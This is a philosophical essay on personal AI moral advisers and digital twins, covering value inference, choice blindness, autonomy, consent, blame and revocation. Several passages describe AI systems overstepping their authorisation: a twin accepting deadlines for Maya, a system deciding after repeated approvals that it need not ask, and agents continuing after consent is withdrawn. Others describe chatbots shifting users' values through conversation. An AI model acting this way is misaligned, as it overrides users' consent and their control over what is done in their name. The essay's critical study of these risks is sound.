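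Giubilini and colleagues say that iSAGE would analyse patterns in the user's history, but they don't explain how. It could fit weights to her values, as researchers did for kidney choices, but separately for each year, and then compare the years. However, real conflicts between values are rare. If loyalty and honesty conflict 20 times a year in someone's records, and she is equally likely to choose either each time, chance alone will typically move the share of loyal choices by about 16 percentage points from one year to the next. An adviser that reported every such shift as a change of character would mostly be reporting chance variation.

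### What researchers have built

Giubilini and colleagues call their contribution "theoretical only". They support it with research on related abilities, such as a finding by Dong and colleagues (2024) that language models judged people's preferences from short descriptions with over 80% accuracy when the models reported high confidence. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had tested these abilities for personalised self-knowledge or moral guidance.

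*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) describes a system that comes close to parts of iSAGE. It extracts a user's values from casual chats, draws them as a graph with links to the evidence, answers questions as the user would, and explains its account of the user's values to them. In one example, the system is asked whether a user voted in a recent election. The user had complained about politics and about being bored at work on election day, so the system infers that they didn't vote. This is reasonable but far from certain, since many people who are bored at work or annoyed by politics still vote. The system does at least show its evidence, so the user can see how weak it is.

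Earlier studies suggest that an adviser's portrait of its user's moral outlook would often be wrong. Deng and colleagues' personal models barely outperformed a population model, and Park and colleagues' interviews usually didn't reveal people's social and moral attitudes. An adviser trained on years of messages would have more material, but most people's messages are about everyday matters such as dinner and train times.

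### Old aspirations or new ones

Even an accurate adviser would need a way to respond when its user changes. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, a *digital duplicate* that represents her as she is and an *aspirational self* that represents the person she wants to be. Each piece of advice aims to bring her closer to her aspirational self.

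Suppose a generous host offers a user a meat dish. Her adviser, which represents her as an aspiring vegetarian, advises her to decline. She replies that she has no wish to be a vegetarian. The adviser may have been wrong about her from the start, or she may have changed. Or the adviser may be right, and she is denying an aspiration she still has, either because she doesn't know herself well or because the smell of the food tempts her.

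An adviser has to tell a real change in the user's values from a lapse, and respond properly to each. Lang calls this difficulty the *anchoring problem*. An adviser that "drops anchor" holds the user to the values she started with and may fail to recognise a real change. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she now says she aspires to and may help her excuse a lapse. Lang's adviser always works towards the user's aspirations rather than her present self, but it has to decide which version of those aspirations to work towards.

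Lang's solution is *co-reasoning*, a continuing conversation in which the adviser and the user must give each other reasons. The adviser contributes patterns from her records, and the user contributes her feelings and experiences. If the adviser doubts her, it has to say why. If she claims to have changed, she has to explain why the adviser should believe it, but she doesn't have to prove that her new values are better. A large, sudden change with no obvious cause requires more explanation than a small, understandable one. The adviser doesn't change its models while the matter is unclear.

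In one of Lang's examples, the adviser tells a utilitarian (someone who thinks we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall) that he should give away his spare wealth. He replies that utilitarianism demands too much. He may have found a good objection, or he may want to keep his money. The adviser could ask whether he used to believe the theory, how he felt when he read the advice, and whether he had ever lived up to his principles before when they seemed too demanding.

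Lang suggests that a person's feelings can help show whether his view has changed or his will is weak. Guilt, or a sense of having betrayed himself, would suggest weakness of will, while finding his old view foreign would suggest a real change. Lang accepts that this evidence can mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he believes it is wrong, yet most readers think his sympathy for Jim is the better guide. Guilt can also outlast the belief behind it. Someone who has left a strict church may feel guilty about working on Sundays for years after she stops thinking it a sin. An adviser that treated her guilt as a sign of her true values would keep recommending a religion she no longer believes in.

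Some evidence suggests that users can benefit when an AI system disagrees with them. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) tested different personas for moral assistants with 360 people. It found that constructive disagreement prompted deeper reflection than uncritical agreement in dilemmas prone to bias, such as those about organ transplants and whistleblowing.

But the conversation may also change the values the adviser is meant to identify. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, chatting with a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities. The study compared 200 adults who either chatted with a model about a dilemma or read a fixed AI-written response to it. Both groups received AI-generated text, so the difference between them suggests that the exchange itself caused the shift.

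### Finding out and making up one's mind

Suppose the nurse asks herself whether loyalty matters more than honesty. She could review her past behaviour, as a biographer would, to find out what she believes. Or she could make up her mind by thinking about loyalty and honesty themselves, including what friends owe each other and what a lie does to the person who believes it. The philosopher Richard Moran distinguished these approaches in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001).

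Moran argued that people normally answer questions about their own beliefs by considering the subject of those beliefs. A person who is asked whether she believes there will be another world war thinks about armies and alliances. If she concludes that a war is likely, she can say she believes it without observing her own psychology.

Moran's account offers an explanation of *first-person authority*, the presumption that a person's sincere statement about her own mind is correct. If people had this authority only because they had the best view of their own minds, we could trust a sufficiently accurate model over them, just as we trust a thermometer over someone's feeling that she has a fever. On this account, the nurse has authority because it is up to her to settle what she believes, and a model that predicted her conclusion with 99% accuracy would still not settle it for her.

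Moran illustrates the danger of confusing predicting what one will do with deciding what to do, using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop gambling. Near the tables, the gambler wonders whether he will keep his resolution. His record suggests that he won't, and knowing this is useful because he could leave his money at home. But if he treats his resolution only as evidence for predicting his behaviour, he is no longer resolving to do anything.

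iSAGE's reply about "the kind of person" who makes the user's choices helps her find out about herself. Moran would not deny that she can learn something this way. He describes a patient in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone. When she thinks about what that person actually did, however, she can't conclude that it was a betrayal. She knows about her attitude much as her analyst does, and something is missing from that kind of self-knowledge.

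Lang quotes Matthieu Queloz's similar objection that a personalised adviser "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang replies that this counts only against advisers that dictate to their users, because co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user. That is a good answer if the user knows roughly who she wants to be. But the adviser needs an aspirational self to aim at even when she doesn't know, so it would have to guess at something she hasn't yet decided. It would do better to tell her that the question is open.

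The nurse's records are still relevant on Moran's account. If she thinks for five minutes and concludes that honesty comes first, she may have formed that view just then, so her answer doesn't show how she ranked the two values last year. Valuing something also involves more than judging it important. It affects what she notices, regrets and will give up, and she can't settle all of that by thinking for five minutes. Giubilini and colleagues draw here on Quassim Cassam, who argues that people infer much of their self-knowledge from evidence such as their choices, feelings and imaginings. A model could add to this evidence, but the nurse would still have to decide what she thinks of it.

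Charles Taylor's *What Is Human Agency?* (1977) complicates the distinction between finding out what matters to us and deciding it. Taylor argued that people often start with a vague, half-formed sense of what matters to them, and that putting it into words makes it more definite and so partly changes it. He also thought that some descriptions distort that initial sense, and that people can deceive themselves with them.

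The nurse might describe covering for a late colleague as loyalty, as not making a fuss, or as cowardice. If she settles on "loyalty", she may feel proud of it and do it again, whereas "cowardice" may lead her to stop. An adviser that supplies a word before she has looked for one therefore influences the value it is meant to report. It will probably choose a common word, because language models learn from what most people write. A careful adviser would ask for her own description first and then offer alternatives.

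### Defending the opposite view

Co-reasoning requires people to be able to explain their values, and reflective endorsement requires them to be able to recognise a description of those values. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a magic trick to test both abilities.

They asked 160 people in a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. One group rated 12 general moral principles, and the other rated 12 issues from current Swedish debate, each on a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Participants then turned back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explained them. Two of the three statements now had the opposite meaning. The original versions were on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page, which exposed the reversed versions underneath. Someone who had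 strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter also summed up each answer ("so you do agree that…?") to prevent misunderstandings.

Participants corrected a little under half of the reversed answers, either on the spot or by saying afterwards that something had felt wrong. They usually assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who didn't know which answers had changed.

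Indifference alone doesn't explain why participants missed reversals of their answers. The answers they failed to correct had moved by 4.4 points on average, about half the length of the scale. Participants were more likely to correct a reversal if they had held the original view strongly, but still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than others.

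This failure to notice that one's choice has changed is called choice blindness. It was first shown with photographs of faces. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, looked for it in Argentina just before a presidential election, testing 56 people face to face and about 2,500 online. In the online survey, they moved each reversed answer only slightly past the midpoint and counted the reversal as noticed if the person wanted to change the answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people choose between two AI-written replies and then justify the one they had rejected.

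| Study | What people judged | Reversals that they let pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles | 56% |
| Hall and colleagues | Current moral issues | 50% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, face to face | Political statements | 60% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Political statements | 55% |
| Wu | Unfamiliar AI-written text | 91% |

Replications differ on whether a false answer affects later views. In an earlier Swedish study, reversed political answers shifted people's voting intentions. None of the Argentine participants tested face to face switched candidates, and online about as many switched without manipulation (3.9%) as with it (5%). Several face-to-face participants explained that the survey had missed what they cared about politically, or that they felt too strongly to vote for the other side. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people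 see themselves, at least briefly, as more open to rival candidates. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) report using the method to change religious attitudes.

Some people who let a reversal pass have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested 64 people with pictures on a computer and measured their pupils, which widen in response to surprise. Their pupils widened at swapped pictures even when they said nothing. After learning about the trick, they could identify 135 of the 206 swaps they had let pass. Many had assumed they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants in Hall and colleagues' study rarely claimed to have noticed a reversal without mentioning it, but they may have been embarrassed to admit it after arguing for the reversed position.

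It also matters who presents the false answer. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Users would presumably correct an adviser less often than they should if it had a reputation for knowing its users well.

People who defend the reversed answer may have changed their minds. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, compare two interpretations of someone who gives reasons for the new answer. She may be wrong about what she chose, or she may be right about her current choice and wrong only in thinking that it was always her choice. The second interpretation fits Taylor's view rather well, since the participant comes to hold a position by finding words for it.

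Participants caught nearly half of the reversals though they had no reason to suspect a trick, which suggests that people do have some moral views of their own. But the experiment seriously weakens the case for treating people's explanations as evidence of those views, because participants' arguments for reversed answers fitted those answers at least as closely as their arguments for genuine answers did. If the nurse reads that she values loyalty above honesty and explains fluently why, her explanation is almost no evidence that the adviser was right.

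### Loyalty or honesty?

Suppose the nurse has used such an adviser for three years. It has found 20 occasions on which she had to choose between loyalty and honesty, and she chose loyalty on 15 of them. For example, she falsely told the ward manager that a late colleague's bus had broken down, and she praised a friend's hopeless business plan. The adviser infers that she values loyalty above honesty, but she says that honesty comes first.

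The adviser could be wrong even if it has counted correctly. Perhaps on eight of the 15 occasions she had only kept quiet about something a friend had told her in confidence, which she doesn't regard as dishonest. Without those, she took the loyal side on seven occasions out of 12, barely more than half. The records may also overrepresent lies, because arranging a lie often leaves messages behind, while nobody wrote about the times she simply told someone the truth.

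Or she may have changed her mind. Perhaps she took the loyal side on 13 of the first 14 occasions but on only two of the last six, after a colleague's cover-up led to a patient receiving the wrong dose. The overall figure is still 15 out of 20, but it mostly reflects her choices before the accident. Lang notes that users tend to reveal which explanation applies by how they object. "I have never thought that" suggests a faulty model, and "I no longer think that" suggests a change. This helps only if the user remembers her earlier view correctly. Choice blindness is a reason to doubt that she does, and so to check the dates of her choices instead.

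If the adviser has described the occasions fairly and the loyal choices continue to the present, she may be mistaken about her values, or she may value honesty more than loyalty and fail to live up to it. Lang groups self-ignorance with weakness of will because in both cases the user wrongly rejects an accurate model, but the two are very different for a model of her moral outlook. If she writes in her diary after each lie that she should have told the truth, she is right about her values, and the adviser has wrongly inferred them from her conduct.

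| Explanation | Her records | Her answers to new cases | Her view of the old occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | The adviser misread or missed many occasions | Mostly honest | Corrects facts that others can check |
| Mistaken self-report | Loyal choices throughout | Mostly loyal | Thinks she acted rightly |
| Change of mind | Loyal choices until a certain point | Mostly honest | Approved then, disapproves now |
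| Weakness of will | Loyal choices throughout, with regrets at the time | Mostly honest | Thinks she acted wrongly, then and now |

Suppose a user has just defended ranking honesty above loyalty. The best evidence that she is wrong about herself would be her choices in new cases. The adviser could give her 20 dilemmas that never mention "loyalty" or "honesty", since those words might lead her to answer in line with her stated ranking. She should answer before she sees any of the adviser's predictions. If she chooses the loyal option in 16 of the 20 and stands by those choices a few weeks later, she has good reason to doubt her description of herself. She would learn very little from choosing it in only 11.

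Her view of the old occasions is easier to bias. If the adviser tells her that she lied for a colleague and asks why, she may well come up with a defence, as Hall and colleagues' participants did. It could instead change the names, ask what the person in the story should have done, and only then tell her that the story was her own. She would need to agree to this kind of exercise in advance, since it involves a small deception.

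Often neither ranking will be right. The nurse may put loyalty first when the lie is about a late bus and honesty first when a patient could get hurt. The adviser's conclusion and her own reply would then both be too crude, but their disagreement would have led to a more accurate description than either. Sometimes there will be no correct ranking, because she has never settled how she ranks the two values.

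### When accepting the portrait makes it true

If the nurse hasn't settled how she ranks loyalty and honesty, accepting a portrait's account of her ranking may make it true. But accepting the portrait can't change whether she lied for her colleague last year or how she ranked the two values then.

Suppose a user is undecided between loyalty and honesty, and takes the loyal side in half of the conflicts between them. The adviser describes her as someone who puts loyalty first. She accepts this and from then on takes the loyal side 80% of the time. The description has become more accurate, although the adviser has learned nothing new about her. If it had described her as putting honesty first, she might have come to fit that description just as well.

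Lang calls this possibility the "interference problem". Users may trust a computer's account of them too much, and a false belief about oneself can become self-fulfilling. He recommends that, by default, advisers make only factual statements, phrased to influence the user as little as possible.

A developer could check for this effect by having the adviser write a portrait of every user but, for the first six months, show the portraits to only a randomly chosen half. If the portraits predicted behaviour better among users who had read them, the difference would measure how far reading them had led people to behave as described. Accuracy among the other users would be the fairer measure of how well the adviser had modelled them.

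Growing into a description isn't always bad. The nurse may read that she puts loyalty first, think about what she owes her friends and how her lies affect other people, and decide that loyalty does matter more. The description then becomes true because she has made up her mind, which is the kind of self-creation that Giubilini and colleagues hope for. Or she may simply accept the description and start acting to fit it. Her behaviour and the adviser's accuracy could be the same in both cases.

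The difference would show if the adviser later told her it had mixed up her records with someone else's. The mistake would not affect her reasons if she had made up her own mind, because they would be about friendship and lying. But if she had only taken the adviser's word, she would lose her reason for thinking she puts loyalty first, though by then she might have got used to living that way.

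## Personal autonomy when a model can judge in one's place

When a patient is unconscious, a prediction replaces a judgement she can't make, but the nurse can still make her own. Suppose a former colleague, who was kind to patients but often late, asks the nurse for a job reference. The nurse has a personal moral model trained on years of her decisions. She could consult it by asking what it predicts she would write, and then make up her own mind. She could defer to it and write whatever it predicts. Or she could let it act by writing and sending the reference in her name while she is asleep.

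All three might produce the same reference, but whether they leave her equally autonomous depends on what autonomy is.

### Two accounts of autonomy

Harry Frankfurt's account of autonomy starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Two addicts may both crave a drug and take it, but one hates being moved by the craving and the other is content with it. For Frankfurt, only the contented addict governs himself, because he endorses the motive he acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that on strict accounts of this type, it doesn't matter where the endorsement came from or whether it is well informed.

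On a second account, autonomy is the exercise of judgement over one's life. A person governs herself if she can assess her motives in light of everything else she believes and wants, and change those that fail the assessment. Some versions add that she must be able to recognise the reasons she actually has. Someone whose upbringing left her unable to question her attitudes would not be autonomous, however happy she was with them.

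Consulting the model is compatible with the nurse's autonomy on both the endorsement account and the judgement account if she really weighs its answer. The accounts differ when consulting it changes her priorities. Conversations with chatbots can shift people's stated priorities, and months of them might convince her that loyalty comes first even though she has heard no argument for it. If she now endorses her loyal motives, she is still autonomous on the endorsement account, but not on the judgement account, because her own reasoning played no part in the change.

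When the nurse defers to the model, her autonomy on the endorsement account again depends only on whether she is content to be guided this way. The judgement account also leaves room for deference because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who follows another's advice still relies on her own judgement that she should follow it. But the nurse now makes one judgement about the model instead of one about each reference, and her autonomy depends largely on whether she would notice a reason to stop deferring. For example, if a draft left out that the colleague had once given a patient the wrong dose, she might object, or she might copy it out.

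The endorsement account concerns the motives that move a person to act, so it is hard to apply when the model acts instead. While the nurse is asleep, none of her motives is moving her to act. She can endorse the arrangement beforehand or the letter afterwards, but if she never reads the letter, nobody has endorsed it. On the judgement account, she exercised her judgement once, when she set the system up. *Cognibit* (2026), a design for digital twins that screen potential new contacts for their users, accepts that people who delegate in this way exercise and surrender autonomy at the same time.

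People who let a model judge for them may also gain control over their lives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* distinguishes from governing oneself. If the nurse used to leave 40 requests a year unanswered, and the model answers them as she would have wished, more of her life goes the way she wants, even though she governs less of it herself.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios. When participants answered in their own words, they tended to favour letting an AI system do much of a task while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation.

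However, keeping the final decision may not protect a person's autonomy much. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that someone who can choose whether to use an AI system's output doesn't necessarily control the action the system carries out. If the nurse approves 40 references in four minutes, she spends six seconds on each and has more or less stopped using her authority to decide.

### Why a predicted yes is not consent

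Suppose a research team wants to use the nurse's health records, and a model predicts with 98% confidence that she would agree. Even if the prediction is correct, the team doesn't have her consent. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) describes consent as an intentional act that empowers somebody else, for instance by giving up a moral objection to what they want to do. A prediction only describes her, so it leaves her objection in place. For her consent to be valid, she must also be paying attention, know the relevant facts, and not be misled or dominated by the people asking.

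Being asked matters even to someone who would have said yes, because she could agree on condition that no insurer sees the data, or ask what the study is for. It matters more to those who would have refused. If the team enrolled 10,000 patients based on predictions that were right 98% of the time, it would enrol 200 people against their will.

A prediction may be the best anyone can do for an unconscious patient, but the research team can ask a conscious person directly. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) imagine a patient called Diego whose clinic tests possible treatments on a model of his mind before trying them on him. Diego thinks that involving his family would do harm, and the model predicts otherwise. He may be wrong about how involving them would turn out, but he can't be wrong in the same way about whether he has agreed to it. Bonagiri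 and colleagues fear that his therapist will see his disagreement as a symptom that the model predicted, when it might be a reason to correct the model.

People tire of repeated requests for consent. Researchers often ask for broad consent once, at the start of a study, but this leaves participants little control over later uses of their data. In *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data*, Norval and Henderson (2019) tried to avoid both problems by predicting people's decisions about individual items. They recruited people in the UK who used social media for health purposes and showed them up to 100 of their own Facebook posts, photos, likes and check-ins. For each item, participants said whether it would be appropriate to share it with a given audience, such as researchers, clinicians or the general public. Models trained on facts about the items, the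 audiences and the participants predicted these answers with what Norval and Henderson call "reasonable accuracy".

Such a prediction is far from consent. The study's audiences were hypothetical, so participants were judging what would be appropriate, not giving anyone permission. Of the 100 people recruited, 33 withdrew or didn't finish, so the models learned only from the other 67. A system trained on people willing to complete a study about sharing their data will probably overestimate how willing other people are to share theirs.

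The nurse could instead authorise her model in advance to answer research requests as she would. A yes from the model would then rest on consent she actually gave when she signed the authorisation. People already authorise human agents to vote at meetings or sell houses for them.

This reply works well if the authorisation is specific. Someone who says "Share my step counts with university researchers, never with companies" has already made the decision, and the model only has to recognise whether a request fits. An instruction such as "Agree to whatever I would agree to" leaves almost everything to the model's prediction. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term *authorization gap* for cases where a model stays within a broad permission but does something the person would not have endorsed in context. In their example, a designer called Maya has a digital twin that attends meetings for her and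 accepts deadlines she would have questioned. Her clients may be entitled to hold her to those deadlines even though she never considered them.

The nurse must also actually have given the authorisation. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks whether a robot has implicit consent if it infers its user's goals and acts without being asked. If so, a prediction that the nurse would sign an authorisation could replace her signature, and the model would again be judging in her place, this time about whether to authorise it. A system that adapts to its user might likewise infer after 50 approvals that it no longer needs to ask. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes preventing this by ensuring that nothing the system learns can affect the consent check.

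Some consent can't be delegated at all. For example, nobody could authorise a model to accept a marriage proposal for them, however accurately it represented their preferences.

### Inspiration, authority and justified deference

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that artificial moral advisers should be "inspiration and not authority machines". In their example, Rahij can let Sonja know that it is raining by telling her or by pointing at the window. Her knowledge depends on his trustworthiness if he tells her, but if he points, she sees the rain for herself. Similarly, an authority machine would tell a user to order the vegan pizza, while an inspiration machine might ask why she would choose it over the steak.

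One argument against deferring on moral questions is that deference can pass on knowledge but not understanding. Someone who has learned only that she shouldn't steal from a friend, and not why, may not know what to do when she is tempted to read the friend's diary. A second argument comes from the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who thinks that people have a duty to their community to use their own moral reasoning. In her view, those who don't are free-riding on others, and the mistakes of parents, priests and philosophers go unchallenged. A third is that virtue takes practice, which people who defer don't get.

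A model of the user's own outlook makes deference more tempting. People tend to think their values are better than other people's, so they may readily trust a machine built on their own. They may also feel they already did their moral thinking when they set it up.

Landes and colleagues count iSAGE, the personalised adviser proposed by Giubilini and colleagues, as an inspiration machine because its purpose is to prompt reflection. That seems generous, since a user who reads that someone like her would probably turn down a job, with a confidence level attached, could easily take the reply as an instruction. By Landes and colleagues' own account, the classification depends on whether the user treats the output as something to think about, which a designer can encourage but can't guarantee.

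Inspiration doesn't require a reliable source. Sonja might find a real mistake in her paper after Rahij jokes that she has messed up the statistics. This is particularly useful for personal moral models, because most individual models tested so far have been only slightly more accurate than population models. A wrong prediction could still start the nurse thinking, but if she deferred to it she would copy the error.

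The argument against deference assumes that the aim is to make the user a better moral agent. But a patient in pain cares more about whether the nurse makes the right decision tonight than about the nurse's moral development. Deference also lets people learn what they couldn't have worked out alone. A nurse who has never lost a child would do well to take a bereaved colleague's word for what not to say to grieving parents, even before she understands why those words hurt. Fileva objects to deference in many cases but not all.

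A personal model also allows someone to defer to her own better judgement. Suppose the nurse knows that by the end of a night shift she loses patience with drunk patients and makes them wait too long. On a day off, she thinks carefully about 50 such cases and fits a small model to her verdicts. She then follows the model near the end of her night shifts. Most of the objections are much weaker in this case because she understands the reasons and did the reasoning herself, though she gets less practice at being fair when she is tired.

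Her deference is justified only if the model matches her considered judgement more often than her tired judgement does. She could check this on her next day off by reviewing some of the night's cases before looking at the model's recommendations. A model of one narrow kind of decision might meet this standard, but a general one probably wouldn't, since the personal models that Deng and colleagues built for everyday dilemmas were right only 63% of the time.

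### Could the model be part of her mind?

If the model were part of the nurse's mind, following it would be more like remembering than deferring. Clark and Chalmers (*The extended mind*, 1998) argued that a mind can include objects outside the body. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

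They identify four features that make Otto's case so clear:

- *Availability*: Otto can get the information without difficulty. A model on the nurse's phone mostly meets this condition, and an occasional lost signal wouldn't matter, because Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep either. A provider that could withdraw the model at any time would be more of a problem.
- *Reliance*: Otto rarely acts without checking the notebook when it is relevant. The nurse makes dozens of small moral choices on every shift and couldn't look them all up. She might rely on the model for one kind of decision, such as which charities to support.
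- *Automatic endorsement*: Otto accepts what he reads. A user who argues with her adviser, as Landes and colleagues would like, doesn't. An authority machine would meet this condition much better than an inspiration machine.
- *Past endorsement*: the address is in the notebook because Otto once consciously accepted it. The same is true of verdicts that the nurse gave and stood by, but not of a prediction about a case she has never considered.

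A plain list of a person's own considered verdicts, if she used it constantly and trusted it, would be a better candidate for part of her mind than a sophisticated model that generates new ones. Clark and Chalmers call their fourth condition, past endorsement, "arguable", because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. But there is a good reason to require it here, because without it, if somebody secretly edited the model and she went on accepting its output, the edits would count as her own moral beliefs.

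The main objection to the extended mind thesis is that depending on something doesn't make it part of you. A climber constantly depends on her rope, but it isn't part of her. Clark and Chalmers can reply that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding action, and a rope plays no such role.

Even if they are right about Otto, the nurse's model is more like a well-informed representative than a part of her, because it doesn't play the role of a moral judgement. An address only has to be available when Otto needs it. A moral judgement also affects what the nurse notices, makes her feel guilty when she acts against it, and can change in response to a good argument. If a friend convinces her that punctuality matters less than she thought, her judgement changes right away, but the model will go on predicting the old one until somebody updates it.

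Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. One can agree without accepting that minds extend beyond the body. Secretly altering a model a nurse relies on would wrong her in much the same way as forging entries in her diary.

### Credit and blame

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested whether people treat the output of a personalised language model as its user's own work. They asked 1,802 participants in the UK, the US, China and Singapore to read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin produces the post with a standard language model, with one fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing, or without AI. The post then helps or harms many people. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

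The table shows how many points personalisation added compared with the standard model.

| Country | Credit for a helpful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| UK | +14.3 | +1.8 |
| US | +17.6 | −2.7 |
| Singapore | +17.6 | +3.7 |
| China | +5.1 | +5.3 |

The increases in credit were statistically significant everywhere except China. In the UK and the US, Robin got about as much credit for writing the post with the personalised model as for writing it by hand. A programming error spoiled that comparison in Singapore. The difference in blame was significant only in China, and it was no longer significant after Earp and colleagues accounted for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either kind of model than for using none.

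By a rough calculation, the results are still compatible with an increase in blame of up to about seven points in the UK and ten in Singapore. But people were clearly more willing to give Robin extra credit for a personalised model than extra blame.

Several participants explained that the personalised model drew on Robin's own ideas and past work. On blame, one wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." If people think about references in the same way, they will credit the nurse for a good reference that her model writes, and they will also hold her responsible for a misleading one, even if she only glanced at it.

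The experiment measured what people think Robin deserves, which may differ from what Robin does deserve. It also didn't cover a reference that the model sends while the nurse is asleep, or a user who checked the text carefully. If the model sends a reference while the nurse is asleep, how much blame she deserves should depend on whether she tested it on old requests and limited what it could send. If the provider changed the model overnight without telling her, the provider should get most of the blame. Bonagiri and colleagues worry about the reverse, in which Maya is blamed because the twin acted as her, and the company avoids blame because the twin was built on her data. They want records of which version acted and with whose permission.

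It is more doubtful that a person deserves credit for a moral decision a model makes for them than for a blog post it writes for them. If the model writes a generous letter that the nurse never reads, the letter may reflect well on the decisions used to train the model, but she hardly acted generously that night.

### Who controls the model, and how to revoke it

If the nurse is to answer for what the model does, she needs to be able to control it. Bonagiri and colleagues think that a person should have enforceable rights over such a model, but that neither the person nor the provider should own it outright. One reason to agree is that if the nurse owned her model, she could sell it, and an employer might demand it as a condition of a job. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* similarly separates owning an agent from holding its mandate, the authority under which it acts. A company could own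 the software the nurse uses while she alone decides what it may do for her.

The person being modeled should be able to inspect the model's description of her and the evidence for it. Others will sometimes need access too, for instance to investigate a harmful letter. But the logs they need may also record what the model inferred about her and when it abstained from acting, so an investigator should see only the part relevant to the complaint.

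*Copying* is harder to control, because other people can build a model of her without using hers. *Mimetic Models* (2022) argues that practising for a date on a model of the other person raises a question of consent, even if all the training data were public. Bonagiri and colleagues call a model made without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent a "shadow twin", and note that institutions already hold much of the data needed to make one. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) warns that AI-generated profiles could influence hiring decisions without the person finding out.

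The right to *alter* the model should depend on what the model is for. If the nurse wants a guide to the person she hopes to become, she can edit it as she likes. If she shows it to an employer as evidence of her honesty, her edits would make it worthless as evidence, so it should include a record of them. Providers need to repair faults and install updates, which can unintentionally change a model's verdicts. The nurse could keep 50 cases she has judged carefully and test the model on them after each update. If eight verdicts changed, she would know which ones to review before letting the model act again.

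Permission to use the model for one purpose shouldn't extend to others. Diego's clinic might use his model to plan his treatment, but his insurer should not be able to use it to estimate whether he will take his medicine. European data protection law already gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data and to object to its use. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because agreeing to have one's data processed is different from agreeing to have one's mind simulated. An inference built into a model is also much harder to correct than a wrong date of birth. They would add rights to know that one is being modelled, to dispute the model's inferences, and to have it frozen or retired where feasible.

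Suppose that after a colleague's cover-up harms a patient, the nurse decides that honesty comes before loyalty. Her model still puts loyalty first, and it has standing permission to write references. She should start by suspending its authority to act, which takes effect at once and requires no retraining. Then she has to deal with what it has already done. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that other AI agents may keep acting as if withdrawn consent were still in force, and that the data may already have reached other people. She would need a list of everyone who had been sent something on her behalf, and the system would have to notify them.

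How hard the model is to correct depends on how it was built. If it works from a file in a prompt, the person it represents can replace her old verdicts with new ones. If developers fine-tuned it on her records, deleting the records doesn't remove what it learned from them, and the developers may have to retrain it. She might want to keep the old version as a record of how she used to think, as long as it can no longer act for her.

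The model might also predict that the nurse will regret revoking its authority. The prediction could be right, since people do abandon their principles when they are tired or tempted. The model's advice can reasonably include this warning, but she must be able to revoke its authority whatever it predicts, or her power to dismiss her own representative would depend on the model's output.

She might still choose in advance to slow revocation. A gambler who has resolved to stop could ask a system that manages his money to wait 24 hours before obeying an instruction to release his savings. Both accounts of autonomy can allow this, because he endorses the restraint when he sets it up and can end it after a day's thought. If the delay had no end, he could not act on a real change of mind.
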